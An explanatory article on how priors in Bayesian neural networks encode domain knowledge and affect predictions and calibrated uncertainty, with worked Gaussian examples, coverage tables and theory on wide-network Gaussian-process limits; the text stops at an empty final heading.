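# Priors in Bayesian neural networks: how domain knowledge shifts predictions and changes calibrated uncertainty

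## Bayesian neural networks, priors and calibrated uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. The distribution starts as a prior, which describes how plausible different weights or input-output functions are before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior. Predictions are averages over the posterior and include a measure of their uncertainty. Because the prior is an explicit part of the calculation, it is a natural place to include domain knowledge, such as a physicist's knowledge that a quantity is never negative or a doctor's that a risk rises with age. Researchers study how much such knowledge improves predictions and how the stated uncertainty changes when the knowledge is wrong.

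### From weights to predictions

A neural network is a function $f(x, w)$ that maps an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, to an output. The weights $w$ are adjustable numbers. Each unit of the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, and layers of such units can approximate complicated relationships. Ordinary training searches for one setting of $w$ that makes the outputs match a dataset $D$.

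The Bayesian treatment needs a likelihood and a prior. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if the weights were $w$; for numerical outputs, the usual assumption is that each observation equals $f(x, w)$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights that does not depend on the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

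$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator, which goes by the names of evidence and marginal likelihood, does not depend on $w$ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. For a new input $x^*$, the predictive distribution of the output $y^*$ is

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

A Bayesian neural network makes predictions by averaging over all settings of the weights, with each setting counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Averaging over the prior instead gives the prior predictive distribution, which describes the outputs that the prior implies before any data. This distribution is useful to examine because experts often have firm opinions about outputs, while hardly anyone has an opinion about an individual weight.

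### Weight decay, and what averaging adds

Many networks that nobody would call Bayesian already contain a prior. Weight decay is a standard remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits the noise in its training data. It adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training error. Now suppose that the noise is Gaussian and that each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\omega$. Taking minus the logarithm of the posterior gives

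$$-\log p(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i, w)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\omega^2}\sum_j w_j^2 + \text{constant}$$

The first term is the squared training error and the second is weight decay. Minimising their sum finds the peak of the posterior, which is the most probable weight vector. Weight decay is stronger when the prior is narrower and disappears when the prior is infinitely wide. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay interprets weight penalties in general as minus the logarithm of a prior.

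However, the peak of the posterior does not capture its spread. Two weight vectors may fit the data equally well but disagree about a new input. Weight decay selects one of them, whereas averaging over the posterior includes both, so their disagreement widens the predictive distribution. The peak is also a slightly odd target. Wolpert pointed out in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* that the most probable weight vector does not in general give the most probable input-output function, and that finding that function requires a correction term.

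In an early test reported in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal trained a network with 16 hidden units to compute a robot arm's position from two angles, using 200 noisy examples. With conventional training and no weight decay, the test error fell and then rose. Averaging the outputs of 250 networks drawn from the posterior gave a squared test error of 0.00559, of which noise accounts for about 0.005. This was only slightly better than the best conventional result, but the method needed no separate validation data to choose the stopping point or the amount of weight decay. Its more distinctive benefit was that the 250 networks disagreed more on inputs outside the region of the training data, indicating greater uncertainty there. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the same behaviour with a model trained on a sine curve only between $-\pi$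 and $\pi$. Outside that range its predictions are wrong, and its stated uncertainty grows.

### How to approximate the posterior

The integrals above have one dimension for each network weight and no closed form, so practitioners use approximate inference. The choice of inference method can change the answer as much as the choice of prior.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle that rolls over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. Each round gives the particle a random momentum, follows its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. The method comes closest to the exact posterior but requires a lot of computation. Neal needed 500,000 passes through the training set for a single run on the small robot-arm network. Stochastic-gradient versions compute each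 step from a small random batch of data and usually skip the accept-or-reject step, which makes large networks practical but introduces some bias.

Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and variances until $q$ is as close to the posterior as it can get. In practice the computer maximises

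$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. The method scales well, but independent Gaussians cannot represent weights that vary together, and the result tends to be too narrow.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network at a peak of the posterior. It measures the curvature there and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature, so weights that the data determine precisely get small variances. The method takes little computation, but it describes the posterior only around that one peak.

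Ensembles are simpler still. They average the predictions of the same network trained several times from different random starting points. Particle methods, such as Stein variational gradient descent, train the members jointly, pulling them towards high posterior probability while pushing them apart so that they do not all end up in the same place. Ensembles remain strong competitors, though not on every task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ensemble clearly beat a single network at recognising images unlike the training data, but the single network was hard to beat at choosing which of its ordinary predictions to withhold.

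The effects of the prior and the posterior approximation are hard to separate. *CLEAR* (2025) cites theoretical and empirical work in which some approximations gave better uncertainty estimates than the exact posterior would have, because the prior, often a set of independent Gaussians, was poor. Good uncertainty estimates from an approximate method are therefore weak evidence that its prior was sensible.

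### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. For numerical outputs, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. If a model predicts the correct mean but half the correct standard deviation, its Gaussian 95% intervals contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

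For classifiers the most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), which does not use bins, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome. Lower values are better.

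A made-up example shows how the two differ. Of 100 days, 60 are rainy. A barometer reads low on 50 days, 45 of them rainy, and high on the other 50, 15 of them rainy.

| Forecast | Chance of rain, low reading | Chance of rain, high reading | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate every day | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Barometer, calibrated | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Barometer, overconfident | 99% | 10% | 80% | 0.145 | 0.62 |

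The overconfident forecast has 99% confidence on low-reading days and is right on 90% of them, a gap of 0.09. On high-reading days it has 90% confidence in dry weather and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.20. The average gap is 0.145.

The base-rate forecast has a perfect ECE, but it doesn't help anyone decide on which days to take an umbrella because it lacks sharpness. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as the concentration of the predictive distributions and recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. In one of its examples, the outcome has variance 1 around a mean that changes from day to day, and the mean also has variance 1. A forecaster who observes the mean and a forecaster who always uses the long-run distribution, with variance 2, both achieve 95% coverage, but the second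 forecaster's intervals are 41% wider. NLL is sensitive to both calibration and sharpness. In the table, even the overconfident barometer has a better NLL than the base rate, although its ECE is worse.

ECE has other weaknesses. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a trick that replaces the top probability of every prediction with the model's overall accuracy. This reduces ECE to zero without changing accuracy, but removes all information about which predictions are doubtful. ECE can also change with the number of bins (*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, 2025), and for a model of fixed quality it shrinks as the test set grows (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). A small difference in ECE between two priors deserves little weight if their NLL and coverage are the same.

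### Uncertainty about the function, and noise

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is noisy or because the data have not settled which function is right. The second kind is epistemic uncertainty; the usual name for the first is aleatoric uncertainty. After a thousand tosses of a coin, its bias is fairly clear, yet the next toss is as unpredictable as ever. For a network with constant Gaussian noise the two parts simply add:

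$$\mathrm{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{w \mid D}\big[f(x^*, w)\big]$$

More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The prior mostly affects epistemic uncertainty, especially for inputs far from the training data, where little else constrains the function. *CLEAR* calls the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks "highly sensitive to the choice of prior".

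Priors are hard to test by coverage because coverage depends on the total variance. On test cases that resemble the training data, noise may make up nearly all of that variance, so a prior that gives badly wrong epistemic uncertainty can still pass a coverage test. The error shows up only on unfamiliar inputs or with small training sets.

### Informative and vague priors

An informative prior uses outside knowledge to concentrate probability on a limited set of possibilities, such as functions in which a drug's effect never decreases with the dose. A vague prior is a wide distribution meant to add as little information as possible. The usual candidate is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance for every weight.

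A prior that is vague about each weight can be very specific about all the weights together. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, stresses that a standard Gaussian in many dimensions puts almost all its probability in a thin spherical shell. With a million weights of unit variance, the length of the weight vector is almost always between 998 and 1,002, a range few people would claim to know in advance. Cold posteriors, which are artificially narrow, often predict better than the proper ones, and Fortuin also takes this as a sign of poor priors.

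Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, survey methods that add domain knowledge by building logical rules into a network's structure, adding terms to its training loss, or shaping the distribution of its weights. In an image task, for example, the position of each pixel can inform the prior on the weights attached to that pixel. Such weight-space priors suit the rather rare cases in which knowledge about the problem translates into knowledge about weights.

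Function-space priors apply to the network's outputs instead of its weights. Adding a penalty $C(f)$ that is large for functions that break a physical law to the loss has the same effect as multiplying the prior by $e^{-C(f)}$, just as weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior. A Gaussian process can serve the same purpose, since it is a distribution over functions that lets a user specify properties such as smoothness directly. Other datasets are a third source of priors, with the posterior from a related task with plenty of data becoming the prior for a task with little.

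### Origins

The main ideas date from the early 1990s. Buntine and Weigend's *Bayesian Back-Propagation* (1991) interpreted the penalty term in network training as a prior probability and derived approximate error bars for predictions. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) developed the Gaussian approximation into a working method and used the evidence $p(D)$ to compare models. In MacKay's experiments, the evidence was a good guide to test error when separate groups of weights had their own decay rates, but a much poorer one under a careless prior that forced a single rate on all of them. Williams's *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior* (1994) argued for replacing the Gaussian with a more sharply peaked distribution that drives unneeded weights to zero. Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996) combined Monte Carlo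 sampling with a theoretical study of the functions that priors on weights imply.

Researchers dropped much of this care over priors when they moved to large networks. In 2021 Fortuin described the standard Gaussian as common practice in Bayesian deep learning, with the prior often treated as a nuisance. *Physics-guided Bayesian neural networks for zonal corrections and uncertainty quantification* (2025) still lists Gaussians with equal variance for every weight as the common choice.

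## Exact calculation: what right, vague and wrong priors do to a prediction

We can calculate the prediction for a single value exactly by hand when the prior and the measurement noise are both Gaussian. This problem has no network, but it does have a prior, data, a prediction and a stated uncertainty. Because the calculation is exact, the inference method cannot be the cause of any poor intervals.

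Suppose an engineer wants to predict the strength of an alloy at one composition. The true strength is $\theta = 10$ in arbitrary units. The engineer has $n = 4$ measurements, each equal to $\theta$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 2$, so their average $\bar y$ has a standard error of $s = \sigma/\sqrt{n} = 1$. An expert on similar alloys supplies the prior, a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$.

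### The posterior as a weighted average

The likelihood depends on $\theta$ only through its distance from $\bar y$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2\tau^2}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\theta-\bar y)^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

Expanding the squares and collecting powers of $\theta$ turns the exponent into

$$-\frac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{1}{s^2}\Big)\theta^2 - 2\Big(\frac{m}{\tau^2}+\frac{\bar y}{s^2}\Big)\theta\Big] + \text{constant}$$

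An exponent of this quadratic form belongs to a Gaussian. Its variance $v$ and mean $\mu$ can be read off from the coefficients:

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{1}{s^2}, \qquad \mu = a\,\bar y + (1-a)\,m, \qquad a = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Precision is the inverse of variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the prior precision and the data precision, and the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the data mean, weighted by those precisions.

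*Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* (Murphy, 2007) gives the full derivation and shows that the prior can be thought of as a number of extra observations. Here that number is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so a prior with standard deviation 1 counts as four measurements. If the expert's mean is 6, the engineer in effect has four real measurements averaging about 10 and four imaginary ones averaging 6, so the posterior mean is 8 on average. A prior with standard deviation 10 counts as only 0.04 of a measurement. As the prior variance goes to infinity, the posterior mean approaches $\bar y$ and its standard deviation approaches $s$, the same values as with no prior.

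### The variance ignores disagreement

The formula for $v$ contains the prior's width, the noise and the number of measurements, but not $m$ or $\bar y$. So with a prior standard deviation of 1 and four measurements, the posterior standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ whether the measurements average 6, 10 or 1,000.

Most people would not expect this, because a sharp disagreement between an expert and the data means something is wrong somewhere, which seems like a reason to become less certain. Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Bayesian Linear Regression*, suspect that most statisticians share this intuition, and they show that several standard models violate it. In one example, the prior puts the probability of a category, the kind of quantity a classifier predicts, at 0.25 and carries the weight of five observations. Ten observations then arrive, all in the category. The estimate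 rises to 0.75, yet its variance falls from 1/32 to 3/256, a drop of more than 60%.

The same thing happens in regression. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in a network where only the last layer is Bayesian. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known, the posterior covariance of the weights is

$$\sigma^2\big(M^{-1} + X^{\top}X\big)^{-1}$$

where $X$ holds the features of the training examples and $\sigma^2 M$ is the prior covariance. The observed outputs do not appear anywhere in it. In a network with a prior on all its layers the result is no longer exact, because the shape of the posterior then depends on the outputs too, but there is no general mechanism that widens the posterior when prior and data conflict.

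Treating the noise level as unknown gives some protection against a wrong prior mean. Suppose the engineer's prior for the noise variance is centred on the correct value of 4 and is worth four observations, and the measurements average 10 with a sample variance of 4. With the expert's mean at 6, Murphy's formulas give an estimated noise variance of 7.5, because the gap between 6 and 10 counts as extra scatter. The 95% interval for $\theta$ then runs from 5.8 to 10.2 and just includes the true value, whereas with known noise it would run from 6.6 to 9.4 and miss it. But the interval is wider for the wrong reason, since the noise variance is really 4. Walter and Augustin call this reaction unspecific because, in a regression, a conflict over one weight inflates the variances of all the weights by the same factor.

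### Right, vague and wrong priors compared

To find the coverage, imagine repeating the four measurements many times with $\theta$ fixed. The posterior mean then scatters around $\theta + (1-a)(m-\theta)$ with standard deviation $as$. The second term is the bias, the part of the prior's error that survives. The 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{v} = 1.96\sqrt{a}\,s$ on either side of the posterior mean. Dividing everything by $as$ gives

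$$\text{coverage} = \Phi\!\Big(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt a} - k\Big) - \Phi\!\Big(-\frac{1.96}{\sqrt a} - k\Big), \qquad k = \frac{s\,|m-\theta|}{\tau^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For a prior with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, $a = 0.5$ and $k = 4$, so the coverage is $\Phi(2.77 - 4) = \Phi(-1.23)$, or 11%. The second term is negligible.

| Prior mean | Prior sd | Measurements | Expected posterior mean | Posterior sd | Root mean squared error | Coverage of 95% interval |
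|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.71 | 2.06 | 11% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 9.2 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 88% |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 9.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 8.3 | 1 | 4 | 9.15 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 86% |
| 6 | 1 | 100 | 9.85 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 88% |

The prior centred on the truth halves the error. Its intervals are narrower than those without a prior, yet they contain the truth more often. Coverage is above 95% because the posterior standard deviation allows for the prior mean being off by about 1, when it is exactly right. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that people who test their software on one simulated dataset should expect this overcoverage if the true value is at the centre of the prior.

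Moving the same prior to 6 leaves the posterior standard deviation at 0.71 but cuts the coverage to 11%. Someone who sees only the posterior cannot tell these two cases apart. A separate check for prior-data conflict could detect the problem, and a mixture prior could reduce its effect, but the standard calculation includes neither.

The vague prior is also centred on 6, but it moves the estimate by only 0.04 and gives 95% coverage. It barely reduces the error, which is 0.99 instead of 1.00.

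The row with a prior standard deviation of 2 is perhaps the most useful for anyone eliciting a prior. The expert's best guess is still 6, but widening the prior from "give or take 1" to "give or take 2" raises coverage from 11% to 88%, so overconfidence about the guess does more harm here than the guess itself. Doubling the prior standard deviation divides $k$ by four because $k$ has $\tau^2$ in its denominator.

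The error from a wrong prior is harder to see in predictions of new measurements, because the noise variance of 4 is much larger than the posterior variance of 0.5. With the wrong prior at 6, a 95% predictive interval contains a new measurement about 85% of the time, while the corresponding interval for the true strength contains it only 11% of the time.

### More data

With 100 measurements instead of 4, the standard error falls to 0.2, while the wrong prior still has the weight of only four measurements. The expected posterior mean is $(4 \times 6 + 100 \times 10)/104 = 9.85$. Coverage recovers only to 88% because the posterior standard deviation has also shrunk, to 0.20, and the remaining bias of 0.15 is a large part of the interval's half-width of 0.38. The bias falls roughly as $1/n$ and the width as $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias shrinks relative to the width, but slowly. It takes about 1,000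 measurements to bring coverage up to 94%.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) contrasts this recovery with the effect of a wrong likelihood, which more data generally cannot correct. If the engineer's instrument reads 1 unit too high, the posterior converges to 11 under any of the priors in the table. The contrast holds for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. In a network with more weights than observations, the prior's influence may last much longer.

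### When a prior improves accuracy

The expected squared error of the posterior mean is its variance plus its squared bias, and without a prior it is $s^2$. The prior therefore lowers the squared error when

$$a^2 s^2 + (1-a)^2 (m-\theta)^2 < s^2$$

Moving the first term to the right and dividing by $(1-a)^2$ gives

$$(m-\theta)^2 < s^2\,\frac{1+a}{1-a} = s^2 + 2\tau^2$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $1 + 2 = 3$, so a prior with standard deviation 1 improves accuracy if its mean is within $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$ of the truth. A mean of 6 is far outside this range but well within the vague prior's limit of about 14.

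Samaniego and Reneau published this condition in 1994. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, conclude from it that however bad the prior mean is, some sufficiently wide prior around it still beats using the data alone. A person does worse than the data alone only by being both "misguided" (making a poor guess) and "stubborn" (putting too much weight on it). This conclusion holds for squared error but not for coverage.

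A prior mean of 8.3 is 1.7 from the truth. The expected squared error is $0.25 + 0.25 \times 1.7^2 = 0.97$, slightly better than the 1.00 without a prior, but the 95% interval contains the truth only 86% of the time. In this example, coverage drops below 95% once the prior mean is more than 1.13 from the truth. Between 1.13 and 1.73, the prior improves predictions but makes the intervals overconfident, so a benchmark that scores only accuracy would rank it above no prior.

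Neath and Langenfeld's paper includes an example of this with real people's priors. Samaniego had asked 99 students for a prior on the proportion of long words, of six letters or more, among the first words on the 758 pages of an edition of Somerset Maugham's *Of Human Bondage*. The data were to be a random sample of 10 pages, and the true proportion was 0.30. For 88 of the 99 students, the prior lowered the expected squared error. Neath and Langenfeld then scored the students' 95% intervals with a penalty for length and a penalty for the distance by which an interval missed. The intervals of 90 students scored better than the interval based on data alone, but 14 of those 90 had coverage below 95%. The lowest coverage was 69%, for a student who guessed 0.11 and gave the data a weight of only $a = 0.30$. By the formula above, this student's prior still reduced the expected squared error by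 about 6%. Another student made a much worse guess, 0.73, but gave the data a weight of 0.8. That prior also reduced the expected squared error, though barely, and its intervals would cover the truth about 92% of the time.

A shortfall in coverage matters more for some uses than for others. Neath and Langenfeld's score penalises near misses only lightly, which is sensible if an error of 0.01 does little harm. It is less sensible for an engineer who needs to know whether the alloy's strength could be below a safety limit.

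### Coverage on average over the prior

Bayesian intervals are always calibrated in one sense. Suppose we repeatedly draw a true value from the prior and then generate data from the likelihood. Then 95% posterior intervals contain the true value exactly 95% of the time, for any prior, likelihood and amount of data.

The proof needs only a change in the order of counting. Imagine a huge list of pairs, each with a true value and the dataset it produced, and sort the list by dataset. Among all the pairs with the same dataset, the true values follow the posterior distribution for that dataset, since this is what the posterior means. The interval was built to hold 95% of the posterior, so it contains 95% of the true values in that group. The same is true of every other group and hence of the whole list. In symbols, with $I(D)$ for the interval and $C(\theta)$ for its coverage when the truth is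 $\theta$,

$$\int C(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = \int p(D)\left[\int_{I(D)} p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta\right] dD = 0.95$$

*Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues, 2004) sets out the steps for particle physicists, who count collisions and set limits on the rates of rare processes.

The result is an average, and coverage at a particular true value can be far from it. With a prior mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, coverage is 99% for true values near 6 and 11% for a true value of 10. The average is still 95% because only about 6 in 100,000 draws from this prior lie 4 or more units from its mean. Heinrich and colleagues note that in some problems a 95% Bayesian interval has zero coverage for certain true values. Coverage for the alloy is close to zero with a single measurement, when the interval contains the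 true value about once or twice in 10,000 repetitions.

For one alloy, then, the theorem's 95% guarantee is meaningful only to someone who accepts the prior as a fair description of where the truth might be. The theorem is more useful to someone who faces many similar problems, because the true values have an actual spread across those problems, which a prior can match or fail to match. Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, describe this as the coverage of a laboratory over its long series of studies. They simulated 500,000 studies of links between exposures and diseases in which most true effects were close to zero. The correct prior gave 95.0% coverage, as it must, with intervals averaging 0.33 in length, against 0.62 for ordinary confidence intervals. They then tried priors that were wrong about how common and how large the important effects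 were. Priors that were too spread out gave coverage of 96% to 97% and average interval lengths of 0.41 to 0.46, still shorter than the confidence intervals. Priors that were too concentrated gave coverage of 90% to 92%.

These losses are mild partly because all the wrong priors were centred on zero, as the true effects were. But the asymmetry between too-narrow and too-wide priors is general, and the alloy example shows it more clearly. Average coverage is 78% when true strengths vary around the prior mean with standard deviation 2 and the prior has standard deviation 1, and 97% when those values are swapped. Experts who are unsure how wide to make a prior therefore lose little by making it too wide.

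Average coverage is less informative when the prior is very vague. A Gaussian with mean 6 and standard deviation 10 puts about a quarter of its probability on negative strengths, which are impossible, and the average counts coverage at those values as fully as coverage near 10. Heinrich and colleagues make a similar point about flat priors, for which very large true values dominate the average. They consider the theorem of academic interest in that case.

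Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, apply this criticism to psychology, where researchers often choose priors for convenience and not because they believe them. They doubt the usual defences, arguing that no default prior works well for every problem, that many studies are too small for the data to outweigh the prior, and that trying a few alternative priors proves little. They propose adjusting the intervals until coverage is at least 95% at every true value. Coverage then no longer depends on the prior being right, provided the likelihood is. The adjustment must also give up some of the benefit of a good prior, because an interval that has to reach 95% coverage for an alloy of any strength cannot rely much on the expert's opinion about this one.

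Programmers use the average-coverage property to test inference software. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes one such test, simulation-based calibration checking, in which the computer draws true values from the prior, simulates data from each and checks whether the true values look like draws from the computed posteriors. A failure reveals an error in the computation. A pass doesn't show whether the prior or the likelihood fits the world, as *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) points out. Unless the check uses test quantities that involve the data, it can even miss software that ignores the data and returns the prior as its posterior, according to work cited in *Posterior SBC* (2025). Such software can pass because its output, like the base-rate weather forecast, is calibrated on average.

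### A prior probability of zero

Every prior so far has been a Gaussian, which gives some probability to every value, so enough data could always correct it. If a prior gives the true value zero probability, the posterior will too, however much data there is, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

Suppose the expert insists that no alloy of this kind can exceed 9, and the engineer truncates the Gaussian prior (mean 6, standard deviation 1) at 9. After 100 measurements averaging 10, the posterior is concentrated just below 9, with a mean of about 8.96 and a standard deviation of about 0.04. After 10,000 measurements, it is still just below 9 but about a hundred times narrower. Coverage is zero throughout, even though the posterior looks more certain with more data.

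The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice against such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* explains that the rule reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for what logic alone can settle. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid many of the constraints that make domain knowledge attractive. Few people would object to a prior that rules out negative strengths. A prior that rules out dose-response curves that fall is riskier, because no amount of data could then lead the model to predict that a drug becomes less effective at high doses.

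A very narrow Gaussian satisfies the rule but can be nearly as hard to correct with data as a prior that breaks it. With mean 6 and standard deviation 0.1, the prior carries as much weight as 400 measurements. Four measurements move the expected posterior mean to 6.04, and a hundred move it to 6.8. The engineer would need 1,200 to move it to 9.

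## Theory: what a prior on weights says about predictions, and whether data override it

In the alloy example, the prior applied directly to the quantity the engineer wanted to predict. In a Bayesian neural network, the prior usually applies to the weights, and what it implies about predictions depends on the architecture: the number and width of the layers, how they connect, and the nonlinear function in each unit, called the activation. Theorists have worked out what such priors imply before any data are observed, and how much of that remains afterwards.

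### A vague prior can imply confident predictions

Suppose a network classifies patients as ill or healthy. It outputs a logit $z$, and the predicted probability of illness is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2.94 means 95%. If the prior on the weights makes the logit for a given patient Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, then a fraction $2\,\Phi(-2.94/s)$ of networks drawn from the prior assign more than 95% probability to one of the two classes.

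| Standard deviation of the logit | Prior draws more than 95% confident | Predicted chance of illness after one identical patient turns out ill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 59% |
| 1.8 | 10% | 68% |
| 10 | 77% | 92% |

A prior with a standard deviation of 10 amounts to a firm belief that symptoms almost settle the diagnosis, in one direction or the other, even though it looks like the vaguest of the three. This is why a single case moves the prediction from 50% to 92%. A standard deviation of about 1.8 comes closest to treating all probabilities alike, and widening the prior beyond that makes it more informative about probabilities.

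The average prediction over the prior is 50% in every row, so the difference can be seen only by checking individual draws.

### Weight variance and activation

A prior on weights can easily produce large logits by accident. One example is a standard Gaussian prior on every weight in a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit fed by a hidden layer of width $H$ adds up $H$ terms. Each term is a weight with variance 1 times an activation whose mean square is half the variance of the input to its ReLU, because ReLU removes the negative half. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the output variance by $H/2$. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) derives this result and the full distribution of the output.

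With four hidden layers of 50 units and an input vector of length 1, the output's prior variance is $25^4 = 390{,}625$ and its standard deviation is 625. If the output is a logit, 99.6% of prior draws give one class a probability above 95%. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) puts the standard deviation for a network of this shape at roughly 1,000, which is far too large for data scaled to unit variance. It also describes independent standard Gaussian priors as common practice at the time.

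The remedy is to divide the variance of each weight by $H$, the number of inputs to its unit. In a ReLU network, a weight variance of $2/H$ keeps the output variance the same from layer to layer. Noci and colleagues suggest choosing the output variance first and then distributing it among the layers.

Even with the right variance, the output need not be Gaussian. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. For a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers, Noci and colleagues find

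$$\text{kurtosis} = 3\left(1+\frac{5}{H}\right)^{L}$$

This is 4.4 for a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and about 34 for one with fifty hidden layers of 100 units. Narrow, deep networks mostly give moderate outputs but occasionally give very large ones.

The activation determines the kind of function the prior favours. Tanh units level off for large inputs, so the prior variance of the output also levels off far from the origin, whereas with ReLU units the standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to the distance. The choice of activation is therefore also an assumption about extrapolation. With tanh units, large inner weights give functions that change in abrupt steps, and small ones give nearly straight lines. ReLU networks without bias terms offer no such control, since multiplying the weights of any layer by a positive constant only multiplies the output by the same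 constant. Giving the layers of such a network different prior variances therefore changes only the scale of the output.

### Wide networks become Gaussian processes

In the 1996 book, Neal showed that a prior on weights has a simple description in function space when the network is very wide. Take one hidden layer of $H$ units,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\phi(u_j \cdot x + a_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the activation and all the weights are independent. Let $b$ have variance $\sigma_b^2$ and each $v_j$ have mean zero and variance $\omega^2/H$. The sum then consists of many small, independent, identically distributed terms, so by the central limit theorem it tends to a Gaussian as $H$ grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero and its kernel is

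$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \omega^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u\cdot x + a)\,\phi(u\cdot x' + a)\big]$$

The expectation is over the prior for one hidden unit. Without the scaling by $1/H$, the variance would grow without limit as units were added.

Later work extended the limit to deep networks and to convolutional, recurrent and attention-based ones. For a deep network without biases, the kernel of each layer follows from the one below:

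$$k_{l+1}(x,x') = \omega^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances given by $k_l$, and the recursion starts from $k_1(x,x') = x\cdot x'$. The width has to grow faster than the depth. According to Noci and colleagues, the heavy tails remain if the two grow in proportion.

For ReLU units the expectation has a closed form. If the outputs for two inputs have correlation $\cos\theta$ at one layer, their correlation at the next is

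$$\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.68 after four and 0.87 after ten. Under the prior, a deep, fully connected ReLU network of this kind therefore tends to give similar outputs for all inputs of the same length, and more so with each extra layer. If the logits are also large, a network drawn from the prior tends to put nearly every input in the same class with high confidence.

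### The variance does not depend on the targets

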